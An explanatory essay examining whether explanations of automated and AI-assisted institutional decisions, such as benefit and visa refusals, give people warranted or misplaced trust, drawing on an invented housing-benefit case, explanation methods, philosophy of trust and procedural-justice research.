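# Do Explanations of Automated Institutional Decisions Produce Warranted or Misplaced Trust?

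## What are automated institutional decisions, and how are they explained?

According to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a guide by the American digital-rights group EFF, public agencies, courts, police forces, employers, insurers and landlords now use software to make or help make decisions about individual people, from benefits and visas to jobs and inspections. Many of these institutions explain the result to the person affected, sometimes because the law requires it. European data-protection law, for instance, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces through several articles of the statute. An explanation here means any account an institution gives of how or why it reached a result, from a stock phrase to a numerical breakdown of a score.

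In an invented case, Joan Petrie works shifts for two cleaning firms and applies to her city council for housing benefit. The benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council's software compares her application with tens of thousands of past claims and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely she is to have misreported her circumstances. The council refuses every application that scores 70 or more. Petrie's scores 74, and ten days later the council sends her a letter refusing the benefit, giving reasons and telling her that she has a month to ask for a review.

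Her score rose mostly because of five irregular cash deposits in her bank account. The refusal is correct if the deposits were wages from an undeclared third job that took her over the income limit, but wrong if they were her sister paying back a loan. The bank records look the same in either case, so the score is the same, and the council could send the same letter.

Housing offices tend not to refuse people on a score alone. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used its housing-benefit algorithm to flag "high risk" claims for staff to review (Big Brother Watch, *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, 2024).

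### What the software does

Petrie's council could have used a fixed-rule system, which involves no statistics. It applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as monthly income under a limit, savings under a limit, and a tenancy in the applicant's own name. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call these systems hand-coded and cite the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. Those platforms typically failed because someone had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy when turning it into software.

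The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes a system used in Catalonia, where the law guarantees a basic energy supply to poor households that stop paying their bills. Civil servants upload the energy company's list of customers in arrears. The system then fetches each household's data, checks it against the criteria and fills in an eligibility report. The same inputs always produce the same result. Officials can in principle explain a refusal from such a system by naming the condition the household failed, but thousands of rules may interact, and the OECD concedes that the data flows can make outcomes hard to understand. Even a clear rule can produce bad decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that declines anyone unemployed for more than six months, which would include women on maternity leave.

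A training procedure, rather than a person, produces the rule behind a machine-learned score. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and the procedure finds the pattern of weights that best predicts those outcomes. Experts can sometimes read the pattern. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression, a formula whose weights auditors can inspect one by one, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a glass-box system. In a black-box system, such as a deep neural network, even experts cannot follow the learned logic in any useful way and have to probe it from outside. With either kind of system, a score of 74 describes how past claims resembling Petrie's turned out, but it establishes nothing about her sister.

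Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to choose which benefit recipients to investigate for fraud until the data-protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, is usually used after the decision has been made. In Petrie's case, the score would already have settled the matter, and an official would give the model her file and have it draft the letter. The letter would be fluent, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees it reflects the actual basis of the decision.

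A Canadian case from February 2026 illustrates how far an explanation can depart from the facts. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, saying that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in its letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the letter included a notice disclosing the use of generative AI and stating that an officer had verified the content. IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer objected.

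Software can supply stock reasons without a language model, as with Chinook, a tool Canadian visa officers have used. According to the court judgment discussed in Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of its modules offers pre-generated grounds for refusal that officers can tailor to the applicant.

These kinds of system are increasingly used together. Florida's lawmakers have put money in the 2027 budget for an AI system that checks eligibility for food assistance, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Rystrøm and colleagues also describe agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as querying several agencies' records for one citizen. Estonia is rebuilding its public-service chatbot,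 Bürokratt, toward this kind of system.

### Who makes the decision

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) points out that writers often use "automated decision-making" for anything a machine does in part or in full. It is more helpful to call a decision automated only when software makes it with no meaningful human involvement, and AI-assisted when an official makes it after seeing a system's score or recommendation. If Petrie's score triggers her refusal letter and nobody opens her file, the refusal is automated. If a caseworker sees the score, reads the file and signs the letter, it is AI-assisted.

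Decisions can also be partly automated. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* compared citizens' views of four arrangements: full human discretion, machine predictions under high human control, machine predictions under low human control, and a decision by the machine alone. Most governments describe their own systems as falling between the two extremes. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the DWP's October answer that it does not use machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, but a model that selects claims for review has some influence over who loses money, even if it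 never refuses a claim.

Canada's immigration system illustrates why it matters whether human review is "meaningful". IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and that officers make every refusal "after thorough review". New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer who cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary-resident file, and who thinks a high-risk flag prompts them to look for reasons to refuse. If the lawyer is right, many of these decisions are nearly automated in practice, even though they are officially only AI-assisted. A fair test of meaningful review is whether the official has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer, and sometimes does.

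An official's involvement also makes a decision harder to explain. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that a person may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so an account of the model alone leaves out the person's part in the decision. They set this problem aside by assuming full automation, which most benefit offices cannot do.

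### Six letters for one refusal

Every version of Petrie's letter opens with "We have refused your application for housing benefit." The version with no explanation then goes straight to the review procedure, and the council has nothing further to produce.

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason and gives no information about the decision:

> We refused your application because, following an assessment, it did not meet the requirements for approval.

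An explanation can be a stock sentence that someone wrote once and software pastes into every refusal. Some actual letters come close to this. An immigration lawyer told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees visa refusals that state only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", without mentioning the evidence the applicant submitted.

The council could instead give the general rule:

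> We pay housing benefit only if we are satisfied that an applicant has reported her circumstances correctly. We refuse applications with a risk score of 70 or more.

This explanation does inform Petrie. But the council's lawyers draft it from the regulations and the system's settings, and everyone the council refuses on this ground gets the same text, so it contains nothing about her.

A list of the data used gets nearer to her:

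> To assess your application we used your application form, your tenancy agreement, six months of bank statements, your employers' earnings reports and your address history.

The software prints the names of the records it read. Petrie could notice from the list that the council had consulted a record she knows to be out of date, but she could not tell which record affected the decision.

Feature attribution supplies that. It lists how much each input pushed the result up or down:

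> Your application scored 74. The average score is 41. Irregular cash deposits added 19 points, changes of address added 11 and a second employer added 8. Regular rent payments took off 5.

The two dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP compares the model's output with and without each input, across the possible combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. In practice it usually approximates this, because the number of combinations grows quickly as inputs are added. The contributions add up to the difference between the individual score and the average (19 + 11 + 8 − 5 = 33, and 41 + 33 = 74). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for cases close to the original. Both methods work on a finished model, and neither needs access to its internal workings.

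The last letter contains a counterfactual explanation, a change in the inputs that would have changed the result:

> If your bank statements had shown two irregular cash deposits instead of five, your score would have been below 70 and we would have approved your application.

An algorithm generates this explanation by searching for a version of Petrie's application that would have passed while staying as similar as possible to the real one. Huang and Grote stress how much depends on what counts as "similar". It may be equally true that Petrie would have passed with one change of address instead of three. There is no natural way to tell whether three fewer deposits is a smaller change than two fewer moves, so whoever designs the search decides, and that choice determines which of several true explanations she reads.

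*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes another common type, the example-based explanation, which would show the applicant past applications that the system treated like hers. This type is awkward for a benefit letter because those applications belong to other people. Haag also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single result, from global ones, which concern the model's general behaviour. The attribution and counterfactual letters are local explanations, while the general rule is closer to a global one.

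### Who reads them, and why

Petrie, the decision subject (the person the decision is about), is only one of the explanation's readers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the questions of people who build systems ("Is the system working as intended?") with those of people affected by them ("Am I being treated fairly?"). A caseworker needs to know whether to overrule this particular 74. An auditor cares less about Petrie than about whether the errors in ten thousand cases fall on one group. A court asks whether the council kept within its powers and gave proper reasons. In Canada, the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* judgment requires those reasons to be transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence.

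Huang and Grote divide the purposes of explanation into justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it will ever score, and part of it is showing that the model is reliable. Nobody can show that from one letter, because it takes a track record, as well as expertise that ordinary applicants lack. Experts therefore have to produce the evidence, and the public can at most be assured that it exists. The developers and the council bear the burden of proof.

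Recourse means showing Petrie how to get a better result next time, on the assumption that the decision was sound. The counterfactual letter was designed for this, but its advice is odd in her case. If the money came from her sister, the council is telling her to stop doing something innocent, and if it was undeclared wages, to keep them out of the bank.

Contestability is Petrie's ability to challenge the refusal and have it reversed if it is wrong. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as giving her information on which she could base such a challenge. That information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Here the relationship is adversarial, and the burden of finding the mistake shifts to Petrie. One counterfactual will rarely serve for both recourse and complaint, because recourse depends on things she can change, such as deposits, while grounds for complaint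 tend to involve things she cannot, such as her race or age, which the council should not have considered.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations slightly differently, into factual, normative, actionable and institutional types, and argues that supplying one does not supply the others. Petrie's attribution letter is only factual. It does not explain why 70 is a just cut-off, how she can correct a wrong entry, or who approved the refusal.

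### Trust, reliance, reliability and legitimacy

Trust is an attitude. People trust a decision, or the system behind it, when they expect it to be sound and stand to lose if it is not. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the system produces. Petrie relies on the decision if she lets the month for review run out, and a caseworker relies on the score by signing the refusal. A caseworker who distrusts the score may still sign, because overruling it requires a form and a supervisor's signature. Petrie may believe that the council got it right and still ask for a review, because the rent is due.

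Reliability is how often a system's decisions are correct for the cases and groups it is used on. If the council's system handles 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, it is 95 per cent accurate overall. But if 100 of the applicants have irregular earnings and 25 of the errors fall on them, the system is wrong for one in four people like Petrie and for fewer than one in thirty of the rest. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that distinguishes sound decisions from unsound ones, and misplaced when it would be just as high if the decision or system were unsound.

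Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide. An authority is actually legitimate if it has the legal power to decide, uses that power within the rules, and can justify those rules to the people who live under them. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy. Across the 27 countries in an OECD survey, 40 per cent of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users. If respondents had no way of knowing how good these systems were, the figure would be the same whether the systems were excellent or terrible.

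Reliability also does not make a system legitimate. A council could use a very accurate score that draws on tax records it had no right to open. A council with full legal authority, courteous letters and public acceptance could also be applying a rule that a programmer typed in wrongly.

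## When does an explanation give good grounds for trust?

A council that applies a mistyped rule can write letters as courteous as a careful council's, and applicants may trust both councils equally. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that more trust is the wrong aim, and that people should place trust "with good judgement", which includes refusing it when the evidence is poor. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill put trustworthiness first, as the quality people have to judge, and described trust as their response to it.

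O'Neill doubted that publishing large amounts of information helps much with this judgement. People place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it. Petrie's attribution letter, which broke her score into contributions, partly allows this. She can compare "irregular cash deposits" with her own bank statements, but she cannot check that the average applicant scores 41.

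O'Neill also warned against inferring trust from what people do. Someone who distrusts tap water can buy bottled water, so drinking from the tap is some evidence of trust. Where people have no alternative, their conduct is poor evidence of trust or distrust. Petrie cannot apply to another council, so her application shows only that she needs help with the rent.

### Relying on software and trusting a council

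Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought we trust people when we can reasonably expect them to treat our interests as part of their own, because they want their relationship with us to continue. A mechanic who wants a customer to return is an obvious example. Petrie's council is a harder case because it will not lose her as a customer if it treats her badly. On Hardin's account, a reviewer with the power to reverse refusals might give her better grounds for trust than a list of score contributions, because the council would then have a reason to care whether it got her case right.

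The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises a problem for this view with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in the relationship and behaves reliably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

The moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how we react to failure. We are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but a friend who lets us down can betray us, because we were counting on their goodwill. Her critics reply that we trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and that a con artist counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. The contrast is still useful here. Petrie can rely on the scoring software much as she relies on a clock, and what matters is how often it is right. But the council chose the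 software, set the cut-off and sent the letter, so it can betray her in Baier's sense.

Philosophers also distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other, since good evidence can mislead and a gullible person may happen to trust something trustworthy. An explanation can contribute only to the evidence for trust.

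Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a testable definition of warranted trust in AI. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated thing it should do, such as predict correctly or avoid discriminating by race. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change how far the person trusts it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded projects can afford both, but this user would go on trusting the model after an engineer had damaged its predictions. The trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good and nothing goes wrong for the user.

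They propose a similar experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a model, make the model worse (or replace it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

### A test for explanations

The explanation in a decision letter supports trust in that decision only if an acceptable-looking explanation is more likely when the decision is right than when it is wrong.

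Suppose Petrie's council sends out 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. A person who picks one at random should put the chance of error at 10 per cent before reading its explanation. If the person then reads the explanation and finds it acceptable, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of error as the number of wrong refusals with acceptable explanations divided by the number of all refusals with acceptable explanations.

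| Share of explanations that look acceptable | Refusals with an acceptable explanation | Refusals with an unacceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of right refusals, 80% of wrong ones | 720 right, 80 wrong (10% wrong) | 180 right, 20 wrong (10% wrong) |
| 80% of right refusals, 40% of wrong ones | 720 right, 40 wrong (5.3% wrong) | 180 right, 60 wrong (25% wrong) |

In the upper row, the explanations are no evidence that a decision was right. Four out of five readers will find their letter acceptable, and if they trust the refusal more as a result, the extra trust is misplaced. In the lower row, an acceptable letter nearly halves the chance of error, and an unacceptable one raises it to a quarter. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If an acceptable letter is twice as likely after a right decision as after a wrong one, receiving one doubles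 the odds that the decision was right, here from 9:1 to 18:1.

The council makes 100 mistakes in each row. Better explanations only help identify which refusals are more likely to be wrong, and nobody benefits until someone reviews those refusals.

The share of refusals that are wrong matters as much as how informative the letters are. If 400 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and the explanations were as informative as in the lower row, 480 right refusals and 160 wrong ones would come with acceptable letters. A reader with one of those letters would face a 25 per cent chance of error, the same as a reader with an unacceptable letter from the better council. The reader cannot tell from the letter how often the council makes mistakes.

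Whether a letter looks acceptable also depends on who reads it. The attribution letter said that irregular cash deposits accounted for 19 points of Petrie's score. A stranger would find that equally plausible whether the money came from an undeclared job or from her sister. Petrie knows its source, so the same letter can be good evidence for her and no evidence for the stranger. The placebo letter, which says only that her application did not meet the requirements, is no use to either of them.

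A finding that explanations increase trust does not show that the trust is warranted. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This modest correlation accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust, and most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. The same correlation could arise if explainability raised trust in good and bad systems alike. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which instils trust by presenting selected data, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide how much to trust the system. A council that chose the most flattering of several true explanations would be practising trust enforcement.

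### How an explanation could pass

Letters help with wrong refusals only if somebody behaves differently because of them. It could be the applicant, the official or the institution.

Petrie could spot the error herself. She reads that the deposits counted against her, recognises them as her sister's repayments and asks for a review. Suppose all 60 wrongly refused applicants in the table's bottom right-hand cell did this and won, and every other refusal stood. The council would be left with 940 refusals, 40 of them wrong, an error rate of 4.3 per cent. For this to work, the letter has to be a faithful explanation, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the decision, and it has to mention something the applicant can check. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations are often poor at revealing mistakes in data or computation. An applicant who did hide a third job also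 has every reason to complain, so the reviewer has to be able to tell a real repayment from an invented one, and the letter doesn't help with that.

An official could spot the error before the refusal goes out. A caseworker looking at the score knows no more about the sister than a stranger does, but she can telephone Petrie or notice that one of the "changes of address" is a misspelt street name. We can measure how well she detects errors by the gap between how often she follows correct advice and how often she follows wrong advice. Suppose that without explanations she follows the system in 80 per cent of cases where it is right and 50 per cent where it is wrong, and that with explanations the figures are 90 and 60 per cent. She agrees with the system more often and may well report trusting it more, but the gap is still 30 points and her overreliance (following wrong advice) has increased.

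Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers on people who make decisions with AI advice. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A caseworker who signs whatever an accurate system recommends will be right most of the time, but by this definition she is complying with the system rather than relying on it appropriately.

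A duty to explain could also make the institution more careful. A council that must justify each refusal might start asking applicants about unusual deposits before it refuses them, or drop a rule it would be embarrassed to state. If wrong refusals fell from 100 in 1,000 to 60 as a result, applicants would have better grounds for trust even if the letters looked equally good in right and wrong cases. To have those grounds, Petrie would need some reason to believe that the duty had this effect on her council.

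O'Neill gives a reason to doubt it. She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth, and that head teachers and employers may write bland, uninformative references. A council in the same position could put its effort into the wording of its letters. Language models make this easier, because an agency can now produce a fluent, specific-sounding letter with almost no effort, even if nobody has looked at the file.

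Each of these routes is an empirical claim, and the evidence discussed in later sections tests each of them.

### Trusting the track record instead

Some philosophers think explanations are the wrong place to start looking for grounds for trust. On this view, people can be justified in believing a process's results without understanding how it works, provided that the process is reliable. Alvin Goldman, who developed the general theory, process reliabilism, illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck.

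Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. Their starting point is that a simulation runs through too many steps for any human to follow, so anyone who insists on inspecting them all will never be justified in believing the output. Researchers can be justified anyway if a reliable simulation produced it. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

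- verification and validation, which check that the program correctly solves the underlying mathematical model and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- a history of successes and failures with similar techniques
- the judgement of experts

They consider expert judgement rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger. To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one modelling individual people and the other modelling populations linked by travel. The simulations gave very similar dates for the epidemic's peak, but their results for the share of people infected differed by 5 to 10 per cent. The modellers could trace this gap to one simulation's simpler representation of who meets whom.

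Durán and Formanek's version is stricter than Goldman's in that it requires researchers who rely on a verification procedure to have reasons for thinking it reliable. This creates a chain of checks on checks, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the argument to medicine, using an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a dose is right because a reliable system produced it, even if they cannot say how. They also criticize explanation tools. A heat map or decision tree meant to show what goes on inside a black box is produced by another algorithm, which may leave out variables that matter. The viewer sees an appealing picture and believes without justification that it matches the model. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory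 to machine learning across the sciences.

This objection applies to Petrie's attribution letter. SHAP, the method that probably produced her "19 points", usually approximates its figures, and she cannot tell how accurate the approximation is. She would need a track record for the explanation as well as for the score. Reliabilism also fits the previous example's arithmetic, because only a record of past decisions could show whether the council's starting error rate was 10 or 40 per cent.

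An algorithm's record of accuracy can go out of date, however. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may still overstate the severity of cancer in people from that postcode, and some of them may have unnecessary surgery. Huang and Grote argue more generally that a test on past data predicts a model's performance only if the test set is large enough and new cases resemble the old ones. An algorithm that is reliable in one place may also be less reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

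Continued monitoring can miss a system's mistakes, as Véliz and colleagues point out. When a patient has an unnecessary tumour removed and stays well, the operation looks like a success, and they think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. Wrongful benefit refusals can be missed in a similar way. If Petrie gives up and borrows the rent, the council's records will show a refusal that nobody disputed, and an evaluator may count it as correct. An accurate track record for a system that refuses people depends partly on wrongly refused people objecting, and they are more likely to object if they have some idea what went wrong. So the reliabilist has a practical reason to want informative letters even if no individual applicant should base her trust on them.

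A good overall record is also weak evidence about a single case. The council's system was right for 95 per cent of all applicants but for only 75 per cent of those with irregular earnings, which is the relevant figure for Petrie. A reliabilist can sensibly answer that she should use the record for people like her, but the group shrinks with every detail she adds, and there is no record for cleaners with two employers whose sisters repay them in cash. At that point the question is a factual one about five deposits, and Petrie is the person best placed to answer it.

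Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Doctors who accept its prediction could still disagree about treatment, as some would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. A council could likewise accept that 74 is a well-tested score and still ask for documents before refusing. Reliabilism also leaves open the moral question of whether the council owes Petrie its reasons, even if those reasons are no evidence that the score is reliable.

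### The decision, the system and the institution

The disagreement is much smaller once it is clear what someone is being asked to trust. Petrie might trust that this refusal is correct, that the scoring system is usually right about people like her, or that the council will find and correct its mistakes. This is why Jacovi and Miller insist on stating the contract.

Petrie's best evidence about the refusal is a faithful explanation that she can compare with what she knows. Her best evidence about the system is an up-to-date error rate, broken down by group, from someone with no stake in the result. A letter can report that rate, but she would be trusting whoever measured it. Her best evidence about the council is its conduct over time, such as how many reviews it upholds, how long they take, and whether it admits to faults before a newspaper finds them. Under what O'Neill calls "intelligent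 accountability", institutions would account for their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. She thought stock performance indicators were a bad substitute for this.

Good grounds for trusting one of the three are only weak grounds for trusting the others. A clear, polite letter may persuade Petrie that the council is decent, and she may then assume that its software is accurate, which does not follow. Or suppose she asks for a review, an official phones her about the deposits, and the council reverses the refusal within a week and changes how it treats cash from relatives. She now knows that the decision was wrong and that the system made a mistake it has probably made before, but she has better grounds for trusting the council than when she applied.

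## Why do people accept decisions more readily when the process seems fair?

If the official who phoned Petrie had listened to her account of the deposits and then upheld the refusal, she would still have no help with the rent. But research going back to the 1970s suggests that she would accept the decision more readily than if she had only received a letter. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. They use the term procedural justice for the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. MacCoun (2005) reviewed the field in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and reported the effect in lawsuits, police stops, tax enforcement and layoffs, and across North America, Europe and Asia.

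These studies measure how fair a process seems. A council could use their results to make better decisions, or only to make bad ones easier to accept, so it matters why perceived fairness increases acceptance.

### Having a say and having the last word

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research by staging disputes in the laboratory. In one experiment, which Diamond and Zeisel describe in a 1977 review of the pair's book, students stood accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest neither. Some students then had an adversary trial, in which each side has its own lawyer present its evidence. Others had an inquisitorial trial, in which one investigator works for the court. Defendants and onlookers both preferred the adversary trial, and students in England,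 France and Germany shared the American preference when Thibaut and Walker asked them to choose between procedures.

The procedure also affected how accurate people thought the verdict was. *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980) describes an experiment in which 111 male students faced a false charge. After the trial, the experimenters told some that they had been acquitted and others that they had been convicted. Students who had been through an adversary trial rated the verdict as fairer, more accurate and less biased, although all the students knew the charge was false.

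Thibaut and Walker explained such results by distinguishing process control, a person's influence over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, influence over the outcome.

| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and a mediator | The parties |
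| Adversary trial | The parties | A judge |
| Inquisitorial trial, in its pure form | A judge | A judge |
| Petrie's refusal by letter | The council, apart from her application form | The council |

People in serious conflict are often willing to let someone else decide, but they want to put their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because someone who cannot control the result can still improve her chances by controlling what the judge hears. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, summarise an earlier experiment that partly fits this view. Students with the evidence on their side were more willing than students with a weak case to hand control to a third party, but both groups liked the adversary trial best.

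The work was relevant to welfare offices because the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970 that states must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. Thibaut and Walker thought their findings supported adversary hearings in disputes over disability benefits. Diamond and Zeisel were wary of such advice because the experiments relied on college students and the inquisitorial trials were sometimes a parody of European courts, where both sides have lawyers who propose evidence and question witnesses.

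Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether the preferred procedure also gets the facts right. In one test of prejudice, half of the participants first heard a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly been unlawful. All participants then heard fifty statements about a new case, split evenly between the two sides. The earlier cases swayed verdicts less when two opposing presenters gave the statements than when one person gave them all. However, MacCoun notes that adversary lawyers passed on a more lopsided selection of the available facts than a neutral investigator did, and that their questioning biased witnesses toward the side that had called them.

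By 1978 Thibaut and Walker had concluded that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about what is true, and adversary procedures suit disputes over how to divide something. Petrie's case looks like the first kind, because it depends on where five deposits came from. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested these ideas on the public in three experiments. Participants associated adversary procedures with fair treatment and inquisitorial ones with factual accuracy, so a person can think a process is fair without thinking it is the best way to find out what happened. Participants were also more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure matched the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial procedure was used to settle a question of fact.

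### Respect and standing

Thibaut and Walker's practical explanation implies that having a say should matter less when it can do little to change the outcome. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) put 119 students into apparent conflicts with one another and varied whether the ruling was binding. Students who could shape the hearing rated it as fairer either way.

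In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, as MacCoun describes it, students came to do a work task, and the experimenter set how much they had to do. One group had no chance to comment. With a second group, the experimenter proposed a demanding workload, asked for opinions and then announced a lighter one. He told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their views, then listened to them and calmly repeated the original workload. The second group rated the procedure as fairest. But the third group rated it as significantly fairer than the first group did, and felt that they had more control, even though the experimenter had told them his decision was final.

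Some of those students may not have believed him. Hildreth, Moore and Blader point out in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (2014) that people in such experiments often think their comments might count. They ran a creativity contest for 129 students, half of whom would win five dollars. Some students could argue for the merits of their entries, while others wrote about their hometowns. Those who argued for their entries were about half a standard deviation more confident of winning, although arguing could not raise everyone's odds when everyone in the room could do it. Their greater confidence explained only part of why they thought the contest fairer. Across all the students, expecting to win and rating the contest as fair were almost uncorrelated, at 0.035.

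Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler offered a relational explanation. People depend on groups for much of what they need, and groups can neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand, including in how officials behave. According to Lind and Tyler, people notice whether the authority is neutral, whether its motives seem trustworthy, and whether it treats them with the politeness and dignity due to a full member of the group. On this account, when the council hears Petrie, she learns that she counts as a citizen there, even if she loses.

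A New Jersey scheme from the 1980s fits the relational account better than the practical one. The state sent car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, a short, informal hearing whose result either side could reject. Officials expected fewer trials and quicker endings, but the share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent, and cases took longer to finish. The motive litigants gave most often was to "tell my side of the story", which they rated above winning or saving money. People may, however, understate their interest in money when an interviewer asks.

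If fair treatment matters because it conveys membership, it should matter less to people who do not see themselves as members. MacCoun cites a survey of union members in which perceived fairness generally predicted willingness to accept a supervisor's decision, but not among those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Courtesy from a benefit office may therefore have the least effect on the applicants who feel most like outsiders, and they may also have the most reason to doubt it.

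### How much the process counts

*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) is the best-known study of this effect outside the laboratory. It covered people and companies whose lawsuits US federal courts had sent to arbitration. Each litigant could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial, so acceptance was a real choice with money at stake. With the rest of the model held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with an estimated rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award (standardised path coefficients). Companies relied on fairness as heavily as individuals did.

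The 0.47 figure does not measure the effect of the hearing alone, because litigants who thought well of their awards also tended to judge the procedure fairer, and much of the award's effect on acceptance came through that judgement. MacCoun also warns against using such figures to decide whether process or outcome matters more, because the result depends on how well researchers measure each variable and how much it varies in the sample.

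Accepting a decision is also different from complying with it. In a California survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authority's motives (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted acceptance far better than the fairness of the outcome did (0.09). All three predicted compliance only weakly (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07, respectively). People comply partly because they fear the consequences of refusing, whatever they think of the official.

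Explanations belong to this research because they are often the only part of the process a person sees. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, treat them as a separate kind of fairness, informational justice, which people judge by whether explanations seem truthful and adequate. The main synthesis, *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they behaved afterwards, for instance whether they cooperated or retaliated. The effects were larger after unfavourable outcomes.

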